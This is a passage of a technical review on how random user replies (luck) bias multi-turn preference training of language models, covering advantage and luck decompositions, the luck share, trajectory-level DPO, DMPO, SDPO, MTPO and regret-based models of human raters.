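Pan and Schölkopf estimate V, A and L without assuming that the probabilities are known. They fit the three together so that their sum matches the observed rewards as closely as possible in squared error. Without constraints, the fit could match every reward by attributing all of it to luck. They therefore require the estimated advantages to average to zero over the policy's replies at every history, and the estimated luck terms to average to zero over nature's moves after every reply. With these constraints, the true V, A and L are the only perfect solution, provided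 the data include every possible transition. The data may come from a different policy than the one being assessed.

The first constraint is easy to impose by subtracting the policy's average. The second requires an average over every possible next state, and the probabilities of those states are unknown. Pan and Schölkopf approximate it by training a separate network to sort transitions into 16 categories, which stand in for the environment's possible responses. The network estimates the probability of each category twice, before and after the next state is known. The luck term is a learned score averaged over the "after" probabilities, minus the same score averaged over the "before" probabilities. In dialogue, the categories might come to represent kinds of user message, such as "gives the details" or "loses patience", but the paper didn't try this.

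It tested the method on five simplified Atari games, three of which have random transitions. It compared training with estimates of both A and L, with A alone, and with neither, running each version for 10 million frames with 20 random seeds. In Seaquest, one of the random games, the average scores with 32-step stretches were 1,225 with both, 822 with A alone and 4 with neither. Estimating L also helped in the other two random games, although the gain in Asterix was negligible with 8-step stretches (162 against 156). Of the two games without random transitions, estimating L didn't help in Breakout but did in Space Invaders, perhaps because the player can't see everything that determines what happens next. Learning the categories raised training time from about 2 hours to 15.

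These are good results for a training method, but the games didn't test whether its estimate of luck in any single playthrough was right. There are also far more possible user messages than next frames in a small arcade game, so 16 categories may lose much more information in dialogue.

When the data come from an older policy, leaving luck out can bias the estimate as well as add noise. Pan and Schölkopf give a small example in which a coin toss decides whether the player gets to choose between rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose the old policy chose each reward half the time and the new one would choose 1 with probability 0.9. The new policy's true value is 0.45, but by their formula, fitting advantages without luck terms gives 0.34, even with unlimited data.

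### Skill relative to which policy?

One objection to calling the advantage "skill" is that it depends on what the model usually does. In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) argue that an action's effect has to be measured against some alternative, and that when there are many, what would normally have happened is a natural choice. But if the model in the example asked 90% of the time instead of 50%, V would be 0.59, and the advantage of asking would fall from +0.05 to +0.01 and that of answering from −0.05 to −0.09. This is harmless for training, since the gap between the two replies is still 0.10.

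An evaluator comparing two models has to score both against the same reference policy, because a model measured against its own habits has an average skill of zero, however good or bad it is. Pan and Schölkopf's equation then implies that a model's average total advantage equals its expected reward minus the reference policy's. For example, a model that always asks scores +0.05 against the policy that asks half the time, which matches the difference between their success rates of 0.60 and 0.55. The luck terms still average to zero, because they depend on how users respond and not on which model is talking.

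The dependence on later turns is harder to remove. Q is defined for a model that keeps its usual policy, so a clarifying question has little value if the model ignores the answer. The same question would become a good move if training taught the model to use the answers. Pan and colleagues argue that advantages at least change less than Q does as the policy changes, and they found this in Breakout. They expect less stability when each action leads into a separate branch that never rejoins the others. Strictly speaking, every conversation is like that, since no two histories become identical after they differ, but in practice many conversations probably return to much the same situation in different words.

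### The luck share

How much of the variation in rewards is luck overall? Sakib proposes a measure called the luck share in *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of training in which compared attempts share the same random draws. Let ω stand for all the draws the environment makes in one attempt at a task. The luck share is

λ = Var(E[R | ω]) / Var(R),

where the expectation averages over the model's own random choices. It is an intraclass correlation: if the model attempts the same task twice under the same ω, λ is the correlation between the two rewards. (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also reports intraclass correlations for AI agents, but to separate the difficulty of tasks from the inconsistency of the agent, so its figures aren't comparable.)

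Sakib measured λ in a simulated back office, where a model with 2 billion parameters used 13 tools to change addresses, cancel orders and the like. Each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of going wrong, for example through a temporary error, an outage or out-of-date information. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight schedules of faults and ran the model eight times under each, which makes 1,024 attempts for each version of the model. If some schedules are harder than others, average rewards will differ between schedules. They will also differ a little by chance, because each is an average of only eight attempts, so the calculation uses the spread within schedules to subtract that part:

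σ²_env = (MS_between − MS_within) / 8, σ²_pol = MS_within, λ = σ²_env / (σ²_env + σ²_pol).

Here MS_between is eight times the variance of the eight schedule averages, and MS_within is the average variance among attempts under the same schedule. Negative values of σ²_env count as zero, so the luck share would be about 0.03 even if the faults made no difference.

At the start of training, λ was between 0.33 and 0.38 in six runs. All six began from the same model, so this spread reflects measurement error. After 100 training steps, λ was between 0.44 and 0.53, perhaps because the model had become more consistent, so the faults made up more of the remaining variation. But the luck in these runs came from tool faults rather than user replies, and Sakib calibrated the faults to make the luck share noticeable. The results therefore show that λ can be measured and that it changes during training,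 but not how large it is in ordinary conversations.

Sakib points out that 1 − λ includes the interaction between the model and its environment, since a fault may ruin one attempt while another recovers from it. So 1 − λ shouldn't be read as the share due to skill either. The example of the patient and impatient users shows how large the interaction can be. Suppose ω fixes the user's type and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the conversation succeeds if the number is below the success probability for that type and opening. With a patient user and a number of 0.90, asking succeeds and answering fails. With a number of 0.50, both succeed. Here λ is 0.90, which leaves 10% of the variance. The advantages account for 1% of the variance and interaction for the other 9%, because whether the choice of opening affected the outcome depended on the draw.

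The luck share λ also depends on what ω includes. If ω fixes only the user's type and the rest of the conversation is redrawn at random, λ falls to 0.49, even though the model and users are the same. A luck share is therefore hard to interpret unless experimenters state which random draws they held fixed.

No published study seems to have measured λ for user replies. The nearest evidence comes from *UserProxyBench* (2026), which tested one agent, built on GPT-5.5, with a range of user simulators. The agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulator. If the reward is pass or fail, differences of that size between simulators can explain at most about 3% of its variance. That figure leaves out the variation in each simulator's replies from one conversation to the next. The agent's pass rate was 52 percentage points lower in conversations where the simulated user strayed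 from its goal, but that gap doesn't isolate luck either, because the agent's own mistakes may have led the user astray.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) sorts failures in customer service tasks, with both human and simulated users, by whether the agent, the user or the environment was to blame. Blame differs from luck because a user can affect the outcome without doing anything wrong. A count of failures also leaves out the conversations that a helpful user rescued.

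A direct measurement could copy Sakib's design, replacing the eight fault schedules per task with eight simulated users and running eight conversations with each user. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 web-development tasks switched between pass and fail when the same model attempted them again, before the simulated user had said anything and with the model's sampling randomness nominally turned off. The repeats are therefore essential, because an experiment that ran each user only once would attribute such switches to the user.

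## When random replies bias preference training

Luck in the user's replies averages to zero when a trainer subtracts one conversation's reward from another's. But a preference dataset records only which conversation won, and the usual training formulas pass the difference between the two conversations through the sigmoid curve σ, which is almost straight near zero and flattens out further away. Because of this curvature, applying σ to the average difference gives a different result from applying σ to each difference and then averaging, so luck can leave a lasting error in the trained model.

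In the example of the patient and impatient users, asking a question succeeds 60% of the time and answering at once succeeds 50% of the time. If a success is worth 4 points and a failure 0, a Bradley–Terry judge comparing one of each picks the success 98% of the time. Q is then 2.4 for asking and 2.0 for answering, so training should give asking a lead of 0.4. When a conversation that asks is paired with one that answers, only asking succeeds in 30% of pairs and only answering succeeds in 20%. In the other 50%, both succeed or both fail, and the judge picks at random. Asking therefore wins 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 55% of the comparisons.

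With unlimited data, the loss in trajectory-level DPO is lowest when σ(lead) equals this win rate. That makes the lead log(0.548 / 0.452) = 0.19, about half of what it should be. Collecting more conversations makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. The error grows as the judge more reliably distinguishes good conversations from bad ones. If a success were worth only 1 point, the judge would pick it 73% of the time, and the lead would be 0.092 instead of the correct 0.10.

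### Where the luck term goes

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, show exactly what trajectory-level DPO leaves out. They start from the goal that DPO is meant to achieve, which is a high reward without moving too far from the reference model:

maximize E[R − η Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ))].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's reply probabilities after a given conversation history have moved from the reference model's, and η sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

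The solution comes from working backwards from the last model turn, H. There, the action value Q\*(s_H, a_H) is just R. At earlier turns it is the average value of the next history:

Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) = E[V\*(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ].

The price on moving away from the reference model changes the formula for V. At each history,

V\*(s) = η log E[exp(Q\*(s, a) / η)], with a drawn from π_ref,

and the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with Q\*:

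π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / η).

Taking logarithms gives

η log[π\*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)] = Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ).

So the amount by which training should raise the log-probability of a reply is a kind of advantage. Adding up these equations over the whole conversation, and using the fact that Q\* at the last turn is R, gives

R = η Σₜ log[π\*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)] + V\*(s₁) + Σₜ [V\*(sₜ₊₁) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)],

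where the last sum runs from the first turn to turn H − 1. Xiong and colleagues label the three parts (A), (B) and (C). Part (A) contains only probabilities that a developer can compute. Part (B) is the same for two conversations with the same prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Part (C) is the accumulated luck from the skill and luck decomposition, except that its values belong to the best policy under the KL price and not to the current one.

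According to the Bradley–Terry model, the winner w beats the loser l with probability

σ(A_w − A_l + C_w − C_l).

Trajectory-level DPO fits σ(A_w − A_l) to the verdicts and drops (C). The paper's printed formula swaps the winner and loser, apparently by mistake. With η = 0.1, a model that starts out asking half the time would end up asking 87% of the time with the example's lead of 0.19, compared with 98% with the correct lead of 0.4.

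Dropping (C) is harmless if the history determines the response the model receives. Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. Running the same code gives the same output, so V\*(sₜ₊₁) equals its own average and (C) is zero. They repeatedly collected new pairs during training and checked only the final answers. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. These results support the method where its assumption holds. For chats in which a person or another language model replies, Xiong and colleagues warn that the same loss is biased and can't lead to the best policy.

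It also gives a bound on the missing term. With probability at least 0.9,

|C| ≤ 4 (Σₜ σₜ²)^½,

where σₜ² is the variance of V\*(sₜ₊₁) given the history and the model's reply. The bound is loose. For conversations in the example where the model answers at once, it is 8 points, although (C) is never more than 2 in either direction. It is more useful for showing what the problem depends on. The bound shrinks to zero as users become predictable, and if every user message is equally unpredictable, it grows with the square root of the number of messages. But the size of (C) isn't the size of the bias, since (C) itself averages to zero. The bias comes from leaving it out of a curved function.

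### Why skipping the user's words isn't enough

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) applies a multi-turn version of DPO to the agent's tokens only. Xiong and colleagues show that leaving out the user's tokens follows from the mathematics. The probability of a whole conversation includes the same user probabilities T(u | s, a) under the trained model and the reference model, so they cancel in the ratio.

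However, although the probability of the user's message cancels, the message's effect on the expected reward, which term (C) describes, remains in the verdict. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) trains assistants on pairs of whole dialogues whose histories contain the user's answers to the assistant's questions, so (C) is zero there only if those answers are predictable from what came before.

Later turns are especially prone to this bias. Suppose a user volunteers everything the model needs, the model writes a mediocre reply, and the conversation is still preferred to the one it is compared with. Trajectory-level DPO then raises the probability of the mediocre reply after that message. A second conversation with the same history and a better reply would correct this, but the data rarely contain one.

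### Putting the luck back

The repair that Xiong and colleagues propose is to estimate (C) and include it. A separate network would learn V\*, a Monte Carlo estimate would supply the average over possible replies, and the difference in estimated luck would enter the loss as an adaptive margin:

−log σ(A_w − A_l + Ĉ_w − Ĉ_l).

In an example pair, the model answered a patient user at once and succeeded, but asked an impatient user a question and failed. The winner had 2.0 points of good luck and the loser had 2.4 points of bad luck, so the margin is 4.4. The strength of a DPO update is proportional to the probability the formula gives the opposite verdict. At the start of training, that probability is 0.50 without the margin and about 0.01 with it, so the lucky win hardly changes the model.

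The margin makes pairs that end the same way much more informative. If both conversations succeed, or both fail, the one in which the model asked a question had 0.4 points less luck. The judge still favors each side equally often in such pairs, so the corrected loss is lowest when asking leads by 0.4, which is the correct value. Without the margin, these pairs pull the two openings toward equality.

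All this depends on having a good estimate of V\*, which random replies also make harder to get. An obvious way to train the value network is to penalize the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the value of the next history s′. But for any given history and reply,

E[(Q − V(s′))²] = (Q − E[V(s′)])² + Var[V(s′)].

The first part is the error that should be small. The second rewards a network for giving similar values to every possible user message, so the network may understate the luck it is supposed to measure. This is the double-sampling problem. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out that two independent next states for the same history and assistant reply would solve it, but logged data can't provide them. A developer can easily have a simulated user respond twice, but a real person who has already answered can't give a second independent response.

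*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) avoids the problem by adding up the errors over a whole trajectory before squaring them, so it needs only the final reward. It derives the method for text generation, where the tokens the model writes fully determine the next state, and *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies it to arithmetic. In a dialogue, however, the sum would still contain (C), so the method doesn't correct for random user replies as it stands.

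Xiong and colleagues left their own fix to future work and noted that it makes direct preference learning less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning. That is a drawback, since people choose DPO largely to avoid training a value network.

Two other papers address errors in DPO, but neither replaces the repair. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) corrects the loss for verdicts that are sometimes wrong, but in the example luck distorts the result even if the judge is always right. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies models that lack the capacity to represent the true rewards. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, DPO can push such a model in the right direction, the wrong one or not at all, depending on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. Luck creates a similar mismatch, because the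 model's reply probabilities alone can't represent a reward that also depends on the user. The mix of pairs may therefore matter in dialogue too, even for a large model.

### DMPO and SDPO

Some alternatives to plain trajectory-level DPO address a different obstacle in the same derivation, which is the normalizing constant that makes the best policy's probabilities add up to one at each history. This constant cancels in a single-turn comparison, where both replies follow the same history, but not over several turns, where the histories differ.

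Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, get around this with a loss called DMPO. Instead of penalizing changes in the model's reply probabilities at each history, they penalize changes in its occupancy measure, which is how often the model reaches a given history and gives a given reply there, with later turns counting for less. The solution then has one constant for all histories. Dividing by the length of each trajectory makes the constant cancel even when one is longer than the other. In the resulting loss, the weight on turn t of a trajectory with T turns, counting from zero, is

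φ(t, T) = γᵗ(1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With five turns and γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.48, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03.

These weights depend only on the turn number and the length, so they don't reflect whether the user was helpful. The derivation also assumes that a model could produce whatever histories the formula makes more likely. In dialogue, the ideal solution would make patient users more common after the same reply, which no model can do. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may be unattainable and call DMPO a good approximation. They also say that no loss can rigorously optimize the objective in dynamic multi-turn environments. That seems too pessimistic for the ordinary KL objective, because the margin proposed by Xiong and colleagues would make the loss exact if the estimates of luck were exact.

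DMPO mostly did only slightly better than loss functions that treat every turn equally. With a Llama 2 model and carefully selected losing trajectories, DMPO earned an average reward of 0.701 compared with 0.698 in a simulated web shop, 0.724 compared with 0.685 on familiar science tasks, and 0.617 compared with 0.611 on unfamiliar ones. None of the tests involved a user who replies. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses DMPO to train agents that work at a computer's command line, where responses are often more predictable than a person's.

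Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, address the user's influence more directly. They warn that one conversation may be rated above another because the other speaker behaved differently, and their method, segment-level direct preference optimization, tries to reduce this effect. GPT-4o identifies an important turn in a poor conversation where the trained model could have done better. The model then generates five new conversations from the history just before that turn, and the best becomes the preferred one if it is better than the original. GPT-4o picks out the stretch of the preferred conversation that made it better, and the loss compares it with a stretch of the same length from the poor conversation. Because the lengths are equal, the constant cancels without DMPO's length adjustment, which Ma and colleagues criticize as lacking a proof.

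They tested it on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations such as negotiations, using a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the model from 0 to 10 on how well it achieved its goal and from −5 to 5 on its relationship with the other character.

| Training method | Goal, against itself | Relationship, against itself | Goal, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 |
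| DPO on whole conversations | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 3.37 | 8.00 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 |

Conversations sampled from the beginning scored higher than those restarted midway, but training on them worked less well. One possible explanation is that some of their quality came from the other speaker. A simpler one is that shorter stretches contain fewer irrelevant turns. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two, and each figure comes from a single test run.

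SDPO still doesn't estimate (C). It removes differences in luck from before the restart, but choosing the best of five continuations favors those that were lucky after it. If a new reply made no difference and every continuation had a 50% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 97% of the time, and the trainer would then reward a change that achieved nothing. SDPO's formula also comes from the same occupancy argument as DMPO's, so it relies on the same assumption that the model can control which histories it reaches.

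### Winning often and winning by much

In the example so far, random user replies only weakened the correct preference, but they can also reverse it. Suppose one reply leads to an outcome worth 1.1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, depending on the user, while another always leads to an outcome worth 1.0. The risky reply is worth 0.66 on average, so the safe one is much better. But a rater who always picks the better outcome prefers the risky reply in 60% of comparisons. Trajectory-level DPO would therefore put the risky reply ahead by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, when it should be 0.34 behind.

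The verdict doesn't record that the risky reply wins by 0.1 but loses by 1.0. A rater who sometimes makes mistakes reveals some of this information, because mistakes are more common when outcomes are close. In this example, the risky reply wins most comparisons only if the rater picks an outcome worth 1.1 over one worth 1.0 more than about 83% of the time.

In a choice between two replies on a pass-or-fail task, the reply that succeeds less often can't win more comparisons than it loses. If the replies succeed with probabilities p and q, the first wins p(1 − q) of the time and loses q(1 − p) of the time, a difference of p − q. The risk that the reply with the worse average outcome wins more often is greater when outcomes have several grades, as in tutoring or writing, and when one kind of reply usually does slightly better but sometimes goes badly wrong.

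Random outcomes can make preferences circular. For example, three replies might each have three equally likely outcomes, with values of 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. Each reply averages 5. But the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible combinations. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this pattern, even though the rater ranks every pair of outcomes consistently.

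A related failure occurs in return-conditioned learning, which trains a model to predict which action a person or program took before getting a given total reward, or return. To get good behaviour, users then ask the model for the action that goes with a high return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this approach on a small gambling task with three actions, each making up a third of the training data. One action is safe and always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time, but its large losses bring its average to −2.5. Among the episodes with a reward of exactly 1, the safe action was used in two thirds and this gamble in one third. A model that imitates those episodes therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

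More data doesn't change these proportions. In the experiment, the return-conditioned model averaged −0.02 at best, while an optimal policy gets 1. The method showed the same weakness in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where it reached 0.57 and did no better with all 5 million frames than with 5% of them.

Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning on a result works reliably only if, given the history and actions so far, the result carries no further information about how the environment responded. Winning a gamble fails this condition because it reveals that the random outcome was favorable. Their method groups trajectories so that the group label doesn't help predict the environment's next response, then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average. It scored 1.0 in the gambling task and 0.81 in 2048. The method needs a good model of how the environment responds,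 which is hard to build for human users.

Preference training has an advantage here, because the data also includes the losing episodes. In a comparison with the safe action, the gamble can tie but never win, so a trainer would correctly learn to avoid it. If a successful gamble gave a reward of 1.1 instead of 1, the gamble would win half the comparisons, and at slightly better than even odds it would win most of them. The comparisons include the losing episodes but don't record how badly they lost.

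### The case for comparing whole conversations anyway

None of this means that trainers must give up whole-conversation verdicts. Lang and colleagues keep them in their MTPO algorithm, but they average over the user's replies before deciding how to change the model. Their measure of success is how often a finished conversation beats one produced by an opposing policy π′. The corresponding action value is

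Q(s, a) = E[P(finished conversation beats π′) − α Σ KL | s, a],

where the expectation covers everything the user might say from that point on, and the sum adds up the penalties for moving away from the reference model, at a price α. The opponent starts from the opening prompt, not from history s. This seems odd at first, but it means that a reply has to be good compared with everything the model could have done from the start, including paths that never reach s.

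In the example, suppose the judge always prefers a success and tosses a coin if the results are the same, and the opponent asks half the time. Ignoring the KL penalty, a conversation beats the opponent with probability 0.525 after asking and 0.475 after answering. The difference of 0.05 is half the true difference in success rates, and luck in the users' replies has averaged out.

At each step, MTPO plays the model against itself and raises the probability of replies with a high Q. Lang and colleagues prove that the model approaches a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, once both are penalized for departing from the reference model. After t steps, the KL divergence between the model and the equilibrium, measured over whole conversations, is at most a constant divided by t + 1. The proof allows random user replies but requires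 exact Q values for every history and reply, which a practical version has to estimate with a value network.

This answers the objection about (C), because the algorithm averages win probabilities over replies and doesn't assume that a single conversation's luck is zero. MTPO would still choose the reply that wins 60% of comparisons over the one with the higher average reward. This choice can be defended because judges often know which conversation was better but not by how much, and in those cases the probability of winning has a clear meaning but an expected reward doesn't. However, maximizing the probability of winning is a poor goal for anyone who cares about rare but serious failures.

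The main test, Education Dialogue, pairs a teacher with a student who has a preferred way of learning that the teacher doesn't know. Small language models played both parts, and Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences. Lang and colleagues compared a variant of MTPO, which plays against a mixture of the current and reference models, with three alternatives. Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations for each comparison, and the MTPO variant won these shares:

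| Opponent | Models with 770 million parameters | Models with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only by imitation | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Trained on judgments of single turns | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| Trained on a reward fitted to whole conversations | 71.2% | 86.1% |

They also tried continuing the conversation to its end from each of two alternative replies before judging them. With a different judge, the basic version of MTPO won 60.4% of the time against a model trained on a reward fitted to these judgments. One explanation they offer is that estimates of how a reply will turn out go out of date as the model changes.

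The second experiment is more relevant to the difference between winning often and winning by a lot. A model plays a car dealer trying to sell at a high price, so one sale can be better than another by a little or a lot. Reinforcement learning that used the price directly averaged 58.4 (95% confidence interval about ±0.3), while MTPO, which received only preferences computed from the prices, averaged 57.1 (about ±0.2). Discarding the size of each win therefore lowered the score only slightly here. When training required first fitting a model to preference data, MTPO reached 58.6, while training on a fitted Bradley–Terry reward reached 53.2.

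These results are encouraging for whole-conversation preferences, though Lang and colleagues call them a proof of concept that used small models and artificial environments. Neither experiment varied how unpredictable the student or the customer was, so the results don't show how much of MTPO's advantage came from handling random replies.

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) extend this approach in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*. They also allow random user messages, but assume a preference at every turn that compares the two conversations up to that point. Their action value compares two histories together with their replies, and averages over the next user message in both conversations. By their analysis, the number of updates needed to get within ε of an equilibrium is proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for earlier methods that used only final preferences. For ε = 0.01, that means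 100 updates instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

The extra verdicts also change the model's training objective. Wu and colleagues argue that when two conversations end up much alike, the one that was better early on deserves more credit. That is reasonable when early progress has value in itself, but it could penalize a clarifying question, because the conversation looks less complete until the user replies.

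## Whether raters judge the outcome or the model's choices

Luck can bias preference training only if it affects the verdicts. The judge in the examples so far preferred whichever conversation ended better, but a rater could instead prefer the one where the model made better choices. Someone watching poker can think a player was right to fold even though the folded hand would have won. A rater who judged conversations that way wouldn't reward a model for having a patient user.

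### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, express the two ways of judging as formulas. Most research on learning from preferences assumes the partial-return model, in which a rater compares the total reward collected in two stretches of behaviour:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(Σ r(τ₁) − Σ r(τ₂)).

For complete conversations with a single reward at the end, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The alternative is the regret model, in which a rater compares how far the choices fell short of the best ones available:

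regret(τ) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)],

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)).

V\* and Q\* are the expected rewards if the model makes the best possible choices from then on, with no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Regret is therefore the negative sum of the advantages, measured against an ideal policy. A conversation in which the model makes no mistakes has zero regret, however it ends.

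The two models can rank the same pair in opposite order. In the example with patient and impatient users, the best policy always asks a question, so V\* at the start is 0.60:

| | Answered a patient user, success | Asked an impatient user, failure |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.10 | 0 |
| Luck | +0.50 | −0.60 |

A rater who follows partial return tends to prefer the successful conversation, while one who follows regret tends to prefer the failed one. If a success is worth 4 points, the partial-return rater does so 98% of the time and the regret rater does so 60% of the time.

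Knox and colleagues start with a simpler definition of regret, for environments without randomness: the value at the start, minus the rewards collected and the value at the end. They point out that this breaks down when transitions are random, because an optimal action can then lead to a worse return than a poor one. In the example, the simple formula gives 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 for answering and 0.60 − 0 = 0.60 for asking, so the better choice appears to have more regret. Their solution is to add, for each step, the effect of the random transition on the expected return:

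[rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁)] − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ).

This is the luck term again, calculated for the best policy. Adding it turns −0.40 into 0.10 and 0.60 into 0, which are the correct regrets.

If raters judged by regret, trajectory-level DPO wouldn't need the correction for luck that Xiong and colleagues propose. Raters would prefer asking to answering in 60% of comparisons, whatever the users were like, and training would give asking the correct lead of 0.4 instead of the 0.19 that outcome-based verdicts produced.

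Regret-based preferences can also reflect the size of possible gains and losses, which outcome-based verdicts don't. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet a rater who always picks the better outcome gives the same verdicts in both cases. A rater who follows regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it lost, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the gamble won. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences, covering every possible pair, are always enough to identify the best policies. But to give these preferences, the rater must already know whether the gamble is worth taking.

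### Which model fits people's preferences?

To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues used a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep and a small amount for most moves. People recruited online learned the rules by playing, with the points described as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Excluding those who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

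The regret model predicted people's choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means it gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. When training used few preferences, the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often. With larger training sets, both models always did.

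This is limited evidence that people judge choices, because the van's moves always had predictable effects, so the experiment couldn't test whether people discount luck. The regret model did better because it takes into account where a clip starts and ends. In one of the paper's illustrations, a car speeding toward a wall hasn't yet lost any points, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape and a small penalty. Partial return scores the first car higher, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Two complete conversations from one prompt have the same starting point and nothing left to come, so the models differ only in how they treat luck.

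Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) included luck in a later study, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by adding tunnels that move the van to a random other tunnel. They compared regret with change in expected return, which is the simple version of regret with its sign reversed and therefore includes luck. When the question was just "Which path do you prefer?", change in expected return correctly predicted 67.8% of the preferences and regret predicted 65.9%. Ten people judged 50 pairs each, so the two measures differed by fewer than ten correct predictions. It remains unclear whether people leave luck out of their judgments, even on a grid.

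### Can instructions change how people judge?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a trainer can get raters to follow a chosen preference model. They tried showing raters each clip's partial return or regret, teaching them to calculate one of the two, and changing only the question. The table gives the share of preferences that matched the intended model, first in a control group and then in the group they tried to influence. The van moved predictably in all of these experiments.

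| Method | Toward partial return | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the figures worked well, but it requires knowing the true rewards, which a trainer normally doesn't. Training also worked in the same game, but the groups may not be fully comparable because the researchers discarded the data of 9 out of 19 people in both the control group and the partial-return group, mostly for poor understanding or inattention, and only 1 out of 11 in the regret group.

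Training in regret didn't carry over to a new game with different rewards. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return (2.4 versus 1.2 on a seven-point difficulty scale), but they agreed more with the rule they were taught (6.6 versus 4.8 out of 7). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret is tiring, and suggest teaching people to estimate it intuitively instead.

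Changing the question would be the easiest method for dialogue, but the results are not promising. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made little difference when moves were predictable. With the random tunnels, the share of preferences that matched regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, though this change wasn't statistically significant. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to encourage judgments that include luck. Instead, it significantly shifted preferences toward matching regret, by a measure based on the likelihood of the preferences. Instructions that mention decisions may therefore not make raters ignore luck.

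### When trainers mistake advantages for rewards

If raters judge choices, a program that fits scores to their preferences learns advantages, even if its designers call them rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that treating advantages as rewards would be harmless if the estimates were exact. The best action at every point has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one, so a policy that maximizes the total still chooses the best action each time. Learning can also be faster, because each score already includes the action's later consequences.

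Errors in the estimates cause the problem. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length, so the data can't determine whether the best actions score slightly above or below zero. A program that can keep gaining points by repeating a loop will avoid finishing, while one that loses points on every loop will try to finish even when it should continue. In 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, Knox and colleagues compared this use of the scores with simply choosing the highest-scoring action. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

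A similar error could affect conversation length. Suppose the estimated score of every model turn is 0.05 too high. Three unnecessary turns would then add 0.15 to the total, more than the 0.10 that the model loses by answering at once instead of asking. Choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn avoids the problem, because the error is the same for every reply. In the grid tasks, including zero-reward steps after the end of an episode brought the best scores closer to zero but didn't eliminate the error.

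Knox and colleagues also use this idea to explain a puzzling feature of early chatbot training. Developers fitted scores to preferences between single replies, then trained the model to maximize each reply's score, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This method is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but it makes sense if raters had already considered what a reply would lead to.

### Outcome bias

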